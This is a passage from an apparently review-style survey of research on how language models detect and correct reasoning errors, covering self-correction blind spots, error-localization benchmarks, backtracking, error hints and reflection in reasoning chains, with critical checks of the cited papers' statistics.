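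One result in the paper shows the opposite pattern. On arithmetic problems it had previously solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim in its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own thought, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside message. The control that repeats the claim in the model's own thought covered only explicit rejections, so the claim's position could also explain this difference.

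The outside labels helped reasoning models less. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B explicitly rejected 76.7% of the claims in the baseline, and no label raised that rate significantly. DeepSeek-R1 rejected every claim in every condition, but each condition had only 10 to 13 trials. Qwen3-30B's rate started at 53.3% and rose 30 percentage points with the memory message, but fell slightly with a user message. These results broadly agree with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot.

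Two other experiments vary authorship more directly. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) changed only a line stating who had written a proposed answer. On average, 40 model versions rated the same answer 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the line named the model itself as the author rather than another model. In the matched test of correction, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels. The errors were too easy for this test to show a difference in correction, but changing the stated author did not produce anything like Tsui's gap.

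In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested models on drafts they had actually written. Four models wrote drafts that broke an instruction, such as one to avoid commas, and a program confirmed that each draft broke the instruction and that a proposed fix corrected it. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the fix in the same conversation, and a model from a different family judged it in a new one. Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good fixes, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The 95% interval for the difference (writer minus other model) runs from −12.9 to +2.7 points, so the experiment found no sign that models defend their own work.

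The outside judges differed in strictness, which weakens that comparison. They rejected 43.6% of the good fixes to Llama's drafts but only 8.8% of those to GPT-4o-mini's, while models judging fixes to their own drafts rejected between 13.7% and 17.5%. The experiment also supplies the correction, so it tests whether a model accepts a fix, not whether it would find the mistake. The proposed fix reaches the drafting model in a new message, like a user-turn error in Tsui's benchmark.

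Authorship may still add to the effect of placement. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that telling models who had produced a piece of work barely changed how they rated it. Placing the work in the assistant's turn made the ratings more favorable, and the effect was largest when the model had actually produced the work.

### A mathematical account of the blind spot

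Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that a model misses its own errors because they grow inside it as it generates. For each step, a matrix J describes how a small change in the model's internal state affects the next state. The product of these matrices, F, describes the effect over the whole text. Its spectral radius, ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. When ρ is below 1, applying F repeatedly shrinks any disturbance toward zero. Their central theorem is that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1.

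The argument doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain. Petrova and Vejsiu treat an external error as fixed text and an internal one as a disturbance in the model's state, but in Tsui's test both errors are fixed text that the model under test did not generate. The proof also assumes, without justification, that a model can't detect a disturbance that grows and can detect one that shrinks. Finally, the spectral radius describes the effect of applying a map repeatedly, while generating a text applies F once. A matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) has a spectral radius of zero, yet it turns the vector (0, 1) into (10, 0), which is ten times as long.

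A second theorem concerns markers such as "Wait". It states that a marker triggers correction if and only if its strength κ exceeds a threshold:

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The proof derives the opposite. It requires ρ + κ(1 + ρ) to be less than 1, which gives

κ < (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ),

and then reverses the sign with a remark about the worst case. The threshold is also useless where it is needed. If ρ is 1 or more, which is when the blind spot supposedly occurs, the threshold is zero or negative and any marker would pass. To account for the effect of "Wait", the paper uses ρ = 0.95, a value at which its first theorem says there is no blind spot to remove.

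The reported measurements are also unconvincing. The paper gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for four text models without intervention, but its own figures for those models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 36%. Tsui reported the same 64.5% average for a different set of 14 models. The paper also gives a correction accuracy of 35.5%, which is 100 minus 64.5, but by Tsui's formula the two add up to 100 only if the model corrects every error in the user's message.

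The claimed match between prediction and measurement comes from a line fitted to two clusters, ordinary models with large blind spots and reasoning models with small ones. Any quantity that differs between the two groups would fit about as well. The paper also counts a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model as trained by reinforcement learning, although such models learn by imitating R1's outputs. The distilled model's small blind spot is evidence against the paper's claim that reinforcement learning is necessary. The paper gives no good reason to prefer its account to the simpler one based on training data and unfinished replies.

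### Errors that the model really made

Self-Correction Bench treats an error as the model's "own" if it appears in the model's reply, even though the model did not make it. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had actually made and put them in the user's message, where planted errors were easiest to correct. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of these cases.

| Model | Planted errors, GSM8K-SC | Own errors, mathematics | Own errors, factual questions |
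|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 4.3% and 9.9% (two sets) | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 6.4% | 5.3% |

The third model, Qwen2-7B, corrected 6.1% of its own mathematical errors. Without the two hardest sources of competition problems, the three models' rates rose only to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

So even with a new reply to write and the error attributed to someone else, these models rarely corrected mistakes they had made themselves. The main reason is probably the one that also fits Phan and colleagues' results, that a model's own errors fall mostly on problems it finds hard. As a rough approximation,

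P(recovery) ≈ P(able to solve the problem) × P(notices the error, if able).

A model that recovers from 9% of its own errors might be able to solve 10% of those problems and notice the error in nine out of ten of them, or it might be able to solve 90% and notice the error in one out of ten. In the first case the model lacks knowledge, and in the second it fails to check its work. Planting errors in easy problems avoids this ambiguity because the model can solve most of them, but for the same reason these tests are a poor guide to recovery in practice.

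The blind-spot formula also stops being useful for such errors, because it divides by the success rate on errors in the user's message. Llama corrected 4.3% of 138 such errors, or about six. If it corrected three of them in its own reply, its blind spot would be 50%, based on a difference of three problems.

A fairer test would use a model's own errors on problems it usually solves. If it solves a problem in 60% of fresh attempts but recovers from its own faulty attempt in only 10%, lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. The errors in Theron's experiment come closest to this, since the models sometimes solved the same problems, but the experiment varied the stated confidence and not the speaker. Even with the low-confidence tag, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from only about a fifth of these errors under ordinary instructions, whereas with Tsui's "Wait" the average on GSM8K-SC reached 79.6%.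 The models and prompts differ, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that a prompt to reconsider would help as much with real mistakes as with planted ones.

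## Finding a mistake and correcting one whose place is known

A model that fails to correct a mistake may have missed it or been unable to repair it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and correcting separately and attributed most failures to not finding the mistake. Reasoning models have since become much better at finding mistakes in finished chains of thought. The paper's claim that models can correct a mistake once they know where it is has held up less well, partly because the experiment used "correcting" in a narrower sense than usual.

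The BIG-Bench Mistake dataset contains 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues (logical deduction), multistep arithmetic, and closing a string of brackets correctly (Dyck languages). For the first four tasks, at least three people with no special expertise read each chain and marked the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the bracket task.

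In the printed example, PaLM 2 has to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", but its last step gives all four words in the right order, so PaLM 2 recovered from its own error without mentioning it. The correct response in the localization test is still to name step four.

The models saw three worked examples, then had to give the number of the first wrong step or report that there was none. Only an exact match counted as correct. GPT-4 did best, averaging 39.8% when it read the whole chain and answered at once, and 52.9% when it judged the steps one at a time. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored between 10% and 15%.

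A model can get scores that low without finding any mistakes. In word sorting, 34 of the 300 chains contain no mistake, so a model that always answers "no mistake" scores 11.33%. In logical deduction, 6 of 300 contain none, so the same answer scores 2.00%. GPT-3.5-Turbo got exactly these two scores on whole chains.

Judging every step separately causes more false alarms, because each judgment is another chance to flag a correct step. Accuracy on chains without a mistake fell as the models generated more text per chain. The effect of the prompt also varied by task. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before judging each step, its score on tracking objects rose from 65.3% to 90.7%, but its score on logical deduction fell from 67.7% to 10.3%.

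### Correcting by writing the step again

Tyen and colleagues tested correction with a method called backtracking. They deleted the first wrong step in one of PaLM 2's chains and everything after it. PaLM 2 then used random sampling to rewrite that step until it differed from the original, up to eight times, and continued from there to a new answer.

The backtracking prompt did not include PaLM 2's mistake or indicate that there had been one. The model only had to write a good next step after a correct beginning, as it does when it solves a problem for the first time. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, call the result "perhaps unsurprising" for this reason. Backtracking can succeed even if the model does not understand its error. In the sorting example, a model that understood the error would write that "hypochlorite"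 is missing and put it back.

The table shows how often PaLM 2 located mistakes and how often backtracking repaired them. The scores for locating mistakes come from whichever of the three prompts worked best for each task.

| Task | Localization score | Wrong answers fixed, true place | Wrong answers fixed, random place | Right answers lost, true place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 16.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
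| Tracking objects | 55.7% | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 38.0% | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 23.7% | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Dyck languages | 17.9% | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Backtracking from the true location of the mistake fixed 7 to 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers than backtracking from a random location. Random backtracking still fixed some, because restarting anywhere before the mistake also removes it.

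But most wrong answers stayed wrong even when the mistake's exact location was known. PaLM 2's scores for finding mistakes were also about as high as its rates of fixing mistakes whose location was known, so these figures hardly support the contrast in the paper's title. The comparison is rough, because the scores for finding mistakes include chains without mistakes, and choosing the best prompt after seeing the results inflates them.

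Backtracking also spoiled some right answers, because a chain can contain a mistake and still end correctly. Suppose a model solves a share a of the problems, and backtracking fixes a share g of its wrong answers and loses a share h of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)g,

which is an improvement only if a is below g / (g + h). For tracking objects, this limit is about 87%. A model that solves 50% of the problems would rise to 68.6%, but one that solves 99% would fall to 92.8%. The estimate of h is shaky, however, since 6.7% is only three chains out of 45.

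Tyen and colleagues also simulated less reliable information about where the mistake was. For most tasks, the gains exceeded the losses once the location was right in about 60% to 70% of cases. No prompt brought PaLM 2 to that level. They also trained a smaller model to locate mistakes, always testing it on a task left out of its training. It reached at most 38%.

### Newer models on the same chains

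Reasoning models do much better on BIG-Bench Mistake. The table gives some of the localization scores that von Recum and colleagues report.

| Model | Word sorting | Tracking objects | Logical deduction | Multistep arithmetic | Dyck languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 62.3% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 17.1% |
| R1 32B | 30.7% | 86.3% | 31.4% | 89.4% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 2.8% | 82.9% | 57.2% | 76.0% | 15.2% |
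| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 50.8% | 83.8% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 38.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50.7% | 92.0% | 78.3% | 90.7% | 73.5% |
| o3 | 64.3% | 92.0% | 82.7% | 91.0% | 88.7% |

The table makes the progress since GPT-4 look larger than it was. GPT-4's scores in the table match its 2023 results with a prompt that asked for an immediate answer, whereas reasoning models write at length before they answer. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 had already reached 90.7% on tracking objects, close to o3's 92.0%. Reasoning training does not guarantee an improvement, since the 32-billion-parameter R1 model scored below GPT-4 on word sorting and logical deduction.

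The two Qwen3 models make a closer comparison because they are the same size and from the same family. The thinking version did far better on word sorting, logical deduction and brackets, but had almost no advantage on the other two tasks.

Von Recum and colleagues see these results as a sign that reasoning models can reflect on their own errors. But PaLM 2 wrote all the chains, so the test measures how well a model checks another model's finished work. A model could do this well and still not stop to check its own reasoning.

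Current frontier models can locate most mistakes in school and competition mathematics, at least when given a reference solution, which makes the task easier. Theron tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which human annotators marked the first error. With a reference solution for each problem, Claude named the exact step in 85 of the 100 wrong solutions, came within one step in 94, and accepted 97 of the 100 correct ones.

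Advanced proofs are harder to check. *ProcessBench* covers problems up to olympiad level, and *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) also uses Hard2Verify, a set drawn from recent international competitions. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, reports that they struggle to find flaws that lie in the argument as a whole rather than in a single invalid step. It also reports that a model that avoids an error in its own proofs may still overlook the same error in another proof.

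Localization scores, like revision rates, need to be compared with those of simple rules. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records from AI agents doing scientific work, 68.1% of first errors occur at the first step. A rule that always names that step therefore scores 68.1%, while random guessing scores about 7%. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests 20 models on the work of tool-using agents, counts an error-free record as a success if the model flags nothing. A model that never flags anything would therefore get a score equal to the share of error-free records, as GPT-3.5-Turbo may have done in 2023.

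### Locating a mistake with the solution at hand

Having the right solution helps models locate mistakes, but less than one might expect. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models wrong solutions to 1,002 school problems and 2,077 competition problems. In one condition, the model also saw the reference solution. In another, it first rewrote the reference solution to follow the wrong solution's method, departing from it only where it was incorrect, and then compared the two.

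| Model | School: no solution | School: reference | School: rewritten | Competition: no solution | Competition: reference | Competition: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

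Choosing a step at random scores 18.3% on the school problems and 9.5% on the competition problems. None of the models tested is a reasoning model, and Claude's results on ProcessBench suggest that newer models would do much better.

The rewriting usually helped because a reference solution may use a different method. If one solution introduces an unknown x and the other doesn't, comparing them line by line will not show where the first went wrong.

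Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for solving problems, did worst. In one case, it copied the original mistake into its "corrected" solution and then wrote several contradictory values of x until the final answer matched the reference answer it had been given. It could solve the same step correctly when it worked on the problem alone.

Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link between solving a problem and locating the error in someone else's solution to it. Their result may understate the link, because most of the models solve nearly all the school problems, which leaves few failures to compare. In two conditions, the model was also given the correct solution, so it didn't need to solve the problem.

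### How far from the mistake models point

A checker can detect an error and still identify the wrong step as its source. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that checkers often reject a consequence of the mistake because the mistake itself looked plausible when they reached it. The half apartment that alerted Llama 3.3 70B in Silver and colleagues' experiment was such a consequence. Wang and colleagues propose checking each step twice, once against what comes before it and once against what follows, and then looking for an earlier source of the error.

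Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, directly measured the distance between an error and the step a model names as wrong. They planted one error in chains of arithmetic and equation solving and asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model, for the earliest wrong step. It often named the right one, and a small share of its answers named a later step. The problems were artificial, so the distance may be greater for misreadings and faulty plans. Srivatsa and colleagues found that models tend to place misunderstandings of the question too late, but show no such tendency when they misplace calculation errors.

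If a model blames a step that comes after the actual mistake and then tries again, it can waste many attempts. Suppose a solution has 20 steps with at least two options at each, and the first step is wrong. Ruling out the first step removes all of the wrong continuations that follow from it, while ruling out a single late step leaves almost all of them open. Wolf and colleagues prove that if a model rules out only steps in the second half until none are left, its chance of getting the first step right stays the same for 2ⁿᐟ² attempts, where n is the number of steps, or 1,024 attempts for 20 steps.

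If the model has a fixed chance of identifying the first wrong step, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the solution. This result assumes that the model never continues from a partial solution it has already rejected. Wolf and colleagues found that real reasoning models often do continue from rejected ones, and they blame this for many failures.

Samanta and colleagues tried to make errors easier to locate by having models write their reasoning in numbered steps. They tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Once told its answer was wrong, each model named the first wrong step, and the system deleted the reasoning from that step onward and let the model continue. For comparison, the model saw the same reasoning as undivided text and had to quote the passage where the error began.

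With numbered steps, 65.5% of the attempts left a beginning free of mistakes, compared with 47.5% for undivided text. (Three Claude models decided where the first mistake was.) But 26.9% of the attempts on undivided text failed outright, mostly because the system could not find the quoted words in the chain, while only 0.8% failed with numbered steps. Among the attempts that worked, the shares are nearly equal:

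65.5 / 99.2 ≈ 66% and 47.5 / 73.1 ≈ 65%.

So numbering the steps mainly made it easier for the models to report a place, though it may also have made larger models slightly more accurate. Where both methods worked on the same response, models with at least 14 billion parameters pointed to a place after the mistake in 25% of cases with numbered steps and 30% without.

### Telling a model where its mistake is

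The models in Samanta and colleagues' experiment gained 15 to 31 percentage points in accuracy when they could try repeatedly and a checker reported whether each new answer was right. Some of this gain must come from the extra attempts. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, a three-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 17% to 51%. Someone who guessed at random and was told after each guess whether it was right would score 94% after ten guesses.

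Continuing from a beginning without the mistake fixed the answer 2.7 times as often as continuing from one that still contained it. This fits the idea that a leftover mistake does harm, but a model may also be better at locating its mistakes on problems it finds easier.

Marking the mistake but leaving it in the text helps much less. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini its own wrong solutions to MATH-500 problems and asked it to correct them. They always told it that the answer was wrong and allowed up to three attempts. The hints marked the faulty text in the solution.

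| Hint | Fixed on the first attempt | Fixed within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Suspect paragraphs, from a trained detector | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Suspect words, from the same detector | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| True error spans | 14.4% | 20.3% |

With the true error spans as hints, the correction rate was 5.9 percentage points higher than with no hint on the first attempt, but only 3.4 points higher within three attempts. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of 236 wrong solutions. If that is the sample size, the model corrected 48 solutions within three attempts with the true spans and 40 with no hint, a difference that could be due to chance. The accuracy of the "true" spans also depends on GPT-5 and o3, which labeled them.

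Min and colleagues conclude that their detector is nearly as useful as the true spans. This is true only because four in five solutions are still wrong even when the true spans are given. Theron's chat models also mostly failed to reach the right answer after being told which step was wrong.

A hint can also do harm if it points to the wrong place. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on their own wrong answers to harder GSM8K problems. The hints came from each model's prediction of where its error was.

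| Model | Wrong answers | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 45 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 43 | 19 |

Li states in the abstract that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek-Chat did slightly better with them. The results show that a model's own guesses about where a mistake is can mislead it. Because the paper doesn't report how often the hints were right, we can't tell from it how much a correct location would help.

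Li also found that GPT-3.5-Turbo recognized 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%. The models never judged a correct solution in this test, so GPT-3.5-Turbo may tend to call solutions wrong whether or not they are. A recovery rate measured without harmless changes for comparison has the same weakness.

### When the wrong solution stays in view

All four rows of Min and colleagues' table look poor compared with solving the problems again from scratch. They had GPT-4o-mini generate ten new solutions to each problem it had got wrong. At least one of the ten was right for 56.4% of the problems, and the most common answer was right for 25.8%. Taking the most common answer therefore worked better than three rounds of correction with the true error spans. It used more attempts but had no information about the mistakes.

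One explanation is that a wrong solution in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat the error. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 reasoning models, which solved problems either from scratch or after reading a wrong draft they were told to verify. On four sets of competition problems, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about six percentage points when shown one wrong draft. Many of the open models lost 10 to 20 points, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lost more.

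gpt-oss-20b sometimes recognized the error but failed to correct it. The last column below includes only the attempts in which it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong.

| Competition | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 28.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 16.4% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 20.5% | 33.9% |

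Each row covers only 10 to 21 problems, and the last column may contain a different mix of them. If models recognize errors more often on easier problems, as might be expected, the remaining gap would be an underestimate. Nvidia's Nemotron models, by contrast, partly recovered after recognizing the error, and sometimes did better than with no draft. Most models still scored well below their normal accuracy when they were told outright that the draft was wrong and warned not to copy its answer.

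Cheng and colleagues used a number puzzle, the Game of 24, to see what the models took from the drafts. A player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches join. The distance between two attempts is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. After reading a wrong draft, the models produced solutions closer to it than those they produced from scratch. The models reused part of the draft's structure even when they didn't copy its answer.

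Removing the faulty material worked better than warning about it. On HMMT 2025, gpt-oss-20b's score rose from 20.5% to 45.8% when it first filtered the draft to keep only steps that seemed correct and useful. Cheng and colleagues also trained the model to start over after judging a draft wrong, which raised its score on AIME 2024 from 17.5% to 40.6%. But the trained model made less use of correct drafts.

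### When the place of a mistake helps

These results suggest that backtracking looked more promising than marking errors because it deletes the mistake instead of leaving it in the solution. However, the experiments used different models and problems, and nobody has compared the two methods on the same mistakes.

The benefit of backtracking also depends on how much correct work it keeps. Suppose a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. A fresh attempt has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of success. If the first mistake was at step nine, going back to that step leaves two steps to get right, so the chance is 81%. If the mistake was at step two, the chance is 39%, hardly better than starting again.

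This calculation is too optimistic, because the step a model got wrong is probably one it finds hard. Tyen and colleagues noticed that PaLM 2 often wrote exactly the same step again, even with random sampling. A model that has misread the question may misread it every time, and knowing where the mistake is then helps little unless the model also learns what is wrong with the step.

Li proposes that stronger models correct fewer of their errors because the ones they still make are deep ones like these. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest of the three, corrected the smallest share without hints, and it classed most of its errors as faulty logic or misread problems. But five corrections out of 30 are too few to establish a difference, and Claude 3 Haiku corrected slightly more than GPT-3.5-Turbo even though fewer of its errors were simple miscalculations.

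The best evidence that an explanation of the mistake can help comes from Samanta and colleagues. In a version without an outside checker, they deleted the suspect step but passed along the model's own explanation of what was wrong. This raised the gain in accuracy from 12.0 to 22.2 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 8.1 to 15.9 for gpt-oss-20b. For the other six models, it made little difference or did harm. The explanation also guided the choice of which step to delete, so some of the improvement may come from locating the mistake more accurately. The two models that benefited were also the most reliable at judging whether their answers were right.

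## Revisions that models make without a planted error

When a reasoning model keeps working after reaching an answer, it usually confirms that answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this on unaltered solutions in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight open reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of competition mathematics problems.

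In their method, a language model recorded every line of a chain of thought that stated an answer to the problem. The text between two such answers counted as one reflection, whether or not it contained a revision marker. A program then checked whether each answer was right. Human annotators accepted 94% of a sample of 426 recorded answers.

Over 90% of the reflections kept the same answer, right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflections took up between a sixth and almost half of the text, but raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

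The 2% understates how well models correct themselves, because most first answers were right and left nothing to correct. A more useful figure is the share of wrong first answers that ended up right. The accuracy figures set a minimum for it:

(final accuracy − first-answer accuracy) / (100 − first-answer accuracy).

It is a minimum because the difference in accuracy also subtracts any right answers that the model spoiled.

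| Model | MATH-500: first → final | Wrong answers fixed, at least | AIME 2025: first → final | Wrong answers fixed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 7B | 85.2% → 90.8% | 38% | 33.8% → 35.4% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9% → 93.9% | 33% | 74.5% → 77.0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% |

By this measure, the models fixed many of their wrong answers on the easier set and possibly very few on the harder one. The MATH-500 figures are uncertain, though, because about 6% of the recorded answers were faulty, which is close to the share of first answers that were wrong. If the recording model recorded an intermediate value as an answer, the solution would seem to contain a mistake that was later fixed.

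Another experiment in the paper measures the value of reflection more directly. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector that stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it stated an answer. This raised the model's error rate from 2.6% to 5.6% on MATH-500 and from 29.2% to 35.0% on AIME 2025. Averaged over the five sets, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the solutions became 29.9% shorter. The result suggests that reflection removes up to a fifth of the errors Qwen3-8B would otherwise make. The true share may be smaller, since the detector must sometimes have stopped the model too early.

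So a check that confirms a right answer isn't necessarily wasted, because the answer isn't known beforehand to be right. The researchers also trained a second small model to predict, from the problem alone, whether reflection would correct anything. Allowing more reflection on problems where it predicted a correction reduced the accuracy loss from 3.8 to 2.9 points, but also reduced the saving in length to 24.5%.

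The paper also reports that models reflect more on easier problems, but this depends on how reflection is measured. Qwen3-8B's solutions contained an average of 6.9 answers on the easier MATH-500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025, and five of the other seven models showed the same pattern. However, all eight models produced more reflection tokens on AIME 2025.

### Training on solutions with more reflection

If reflection rarely changes an answer, a model might learn just as much from solutions without it. To test this, Kang and colleagues took solutions that stated the right answer more than six times and made six training sets by cutting them after the first answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set, using 28 million tokens each time.

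Solutions cut after the sixth answer worked better than those cut after the first, even though they covered only half as many problems. With solutions by Qwen3-8B, the gain was 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and 0.3 from reflection. With solutions by DeepSeek-R1, reflection contributed 1.15 of the 3.8 points gained. Similarly, in two models that had gone through reinforcement learning, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3.

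A second experiment varied the share of solutions in which reflection corrected a wrong answer. For each of about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one such solution and one in which reflection only confirmed right answers. They mixed the two types in five proportions, from 0% to 100% corrective. The proportion made no consistent difference. After a wrong answer, the next answer was right 5.0% to 5.9% of the time for the Llama models and 3.6% to 4.6% for the Qwen models.

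Models may still learn from examples of correction. The solutions that only confirmed right answers may contain mistakes that the model fixed before stating any answer, which the labeling method does not detect.

Corrections at that earlier stage may also work better. *FoE* (2026) inserted prompts that signaled an error early in a solution. True corrections made up 67.1% of the responses in a model's first solution to a problem, but they were no longer the most common response in later solutions to the same problem.

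### Changes of approach and accuracy

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compares the accuracy of solutions that contain a natural revision with that of solutions that don't, using more than a million chains of thought. A program first searched for phrases such as "wait", "actually" and "I was wrong". GPT-4o then judged whether the model had materially revised its earlier idea, and uncertain cases counted as no revision.

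These "reasoning shifts" are a narrower category than the revisions in planted-error tests. The instructions for the human annotators who checked the labels excluded minor arithmetic fixes, so correcting "3 + 4 = 6" would not count. The category was also hard to apply. On 20 chains, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of annotators 90% of the time, but pairs of annotators agreed only 70% of the time.

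Shifts appeared in 6.31% of the chains. Most of the data came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which the researchers trained with reinforcement learning and tested at 20 points along the way. Its solutions were right in 2.57% of cases with a shift and 16.44% of cases without one.

| Task | Solutions with a shift | Right with a shift | Right without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
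| MATH-500 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour (sliding-block puzzles) | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the overall gap comes from pooling these tasks. About 83% of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved. If shifts made no difference to accuracy on any task, pooled accuracy would still be about 5.1% with a shift and 16.2% without, a gap of 11 points compared with the 14 observed.

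Difficulty has the same effect within a task, because hard problems produce both more errors and more revisions. When the researchers compared solutions to the same problem, the gap shrank from 18.4 to 8.3 points on MATH-500, and they found no reliable difference on crosswords.

Difficulty can even make a helpful revision look harmful. Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and revises 10% of its solutions to the easy ones and 50% of its solutions to the hard ones. Suppose also that revising raises its accuracy from 90% to 95% on the easy problems and from 30% to 40% on the hard ones. Overall, its revised solutions would be right 49% of the time and its unrevised ones 69%.

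Comparing solutions to the same problem doesn't fully solve this, because there is more reason to change approach when a solution is going badly. The test should compare revising with not revising after the same mistake. Such pairs are rare in observational data, but an experimenter can create them by planting an error and then adding or withholding a "Wait".

The set-up may also have made shifts less effective. The mathematics prompt limited each solution to 750 tokens, which left little room to start again. DeepSeek-R1, tested with matching prompts, solved about half of MATH-500, while the later version that Kang's group tested solved 98.4%. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often DeepSeek-R1 shifted, 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

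d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable generation rather than a means of self-correction. Their data fit that view, but they also fit the view that models shift when they are in trouble and sometimes recover.

The researchers also had the models try each problem again after the words "Wait, we need to reconsider." This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected about 23% of the wrong solutions but also made about 23% of the right ones wrong. As with backtracking, the prompt would at those rates lower the accuracy of a model that already solved more than about half of the problems.

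### Where "wait" occurs

Models also write "wait" more often in wrong solutions. In *Oops, Wait*, the 32-billion-parameter R1 model gave "wait" an average probability of 25.75% at the start of a paragraph in wrong solutions and 15.40% in right ones. This fits the idea that "wait" signals trouble but doesn't show whether writing the word helps.

The study therefore looked at when the model reached the right answer. The researchers cut each chain of thought at successive points, asked for the answer, and calculated the probability the model gave the right one. They located the largest jump in this probability by comparing its average over four points with its average over the four before them. They labeled each "wait" by whether it came before or after the jump.

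The researchers compared the R1 model, which learned from about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, which started from the same base model but learned from only about 1,000. When R1 wrote "wait", the probability of the right answer was about four times as likely to rise by more than 80 percentage points soon afterwards. Training on more examples may have taught R1 to write the word at more useful moments.

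Each "wait" is labeled according to what happens later, so one labeled as coming before the jump always precedes a jump. The order is therefore not evidence that the word caused the jump. The method also does not check whether the text before the "wait" contained a mistake. The paper describes its analysis as correlational.

### Corrections prompted by evidence or suspicion

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, used GPT-5 to find solutions in which a model took a wrong path, identified it as wrong, changed course and reached the right answer. GPT-5 then judged whether evidence or suspicion had prompted each change. Evidence means an explicit sign of trouble, such as a negative angle or a value that breaks a condition in the problem. Suspicion means a remark such as "let me double-check" when nothing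 has visibly gone wrong.

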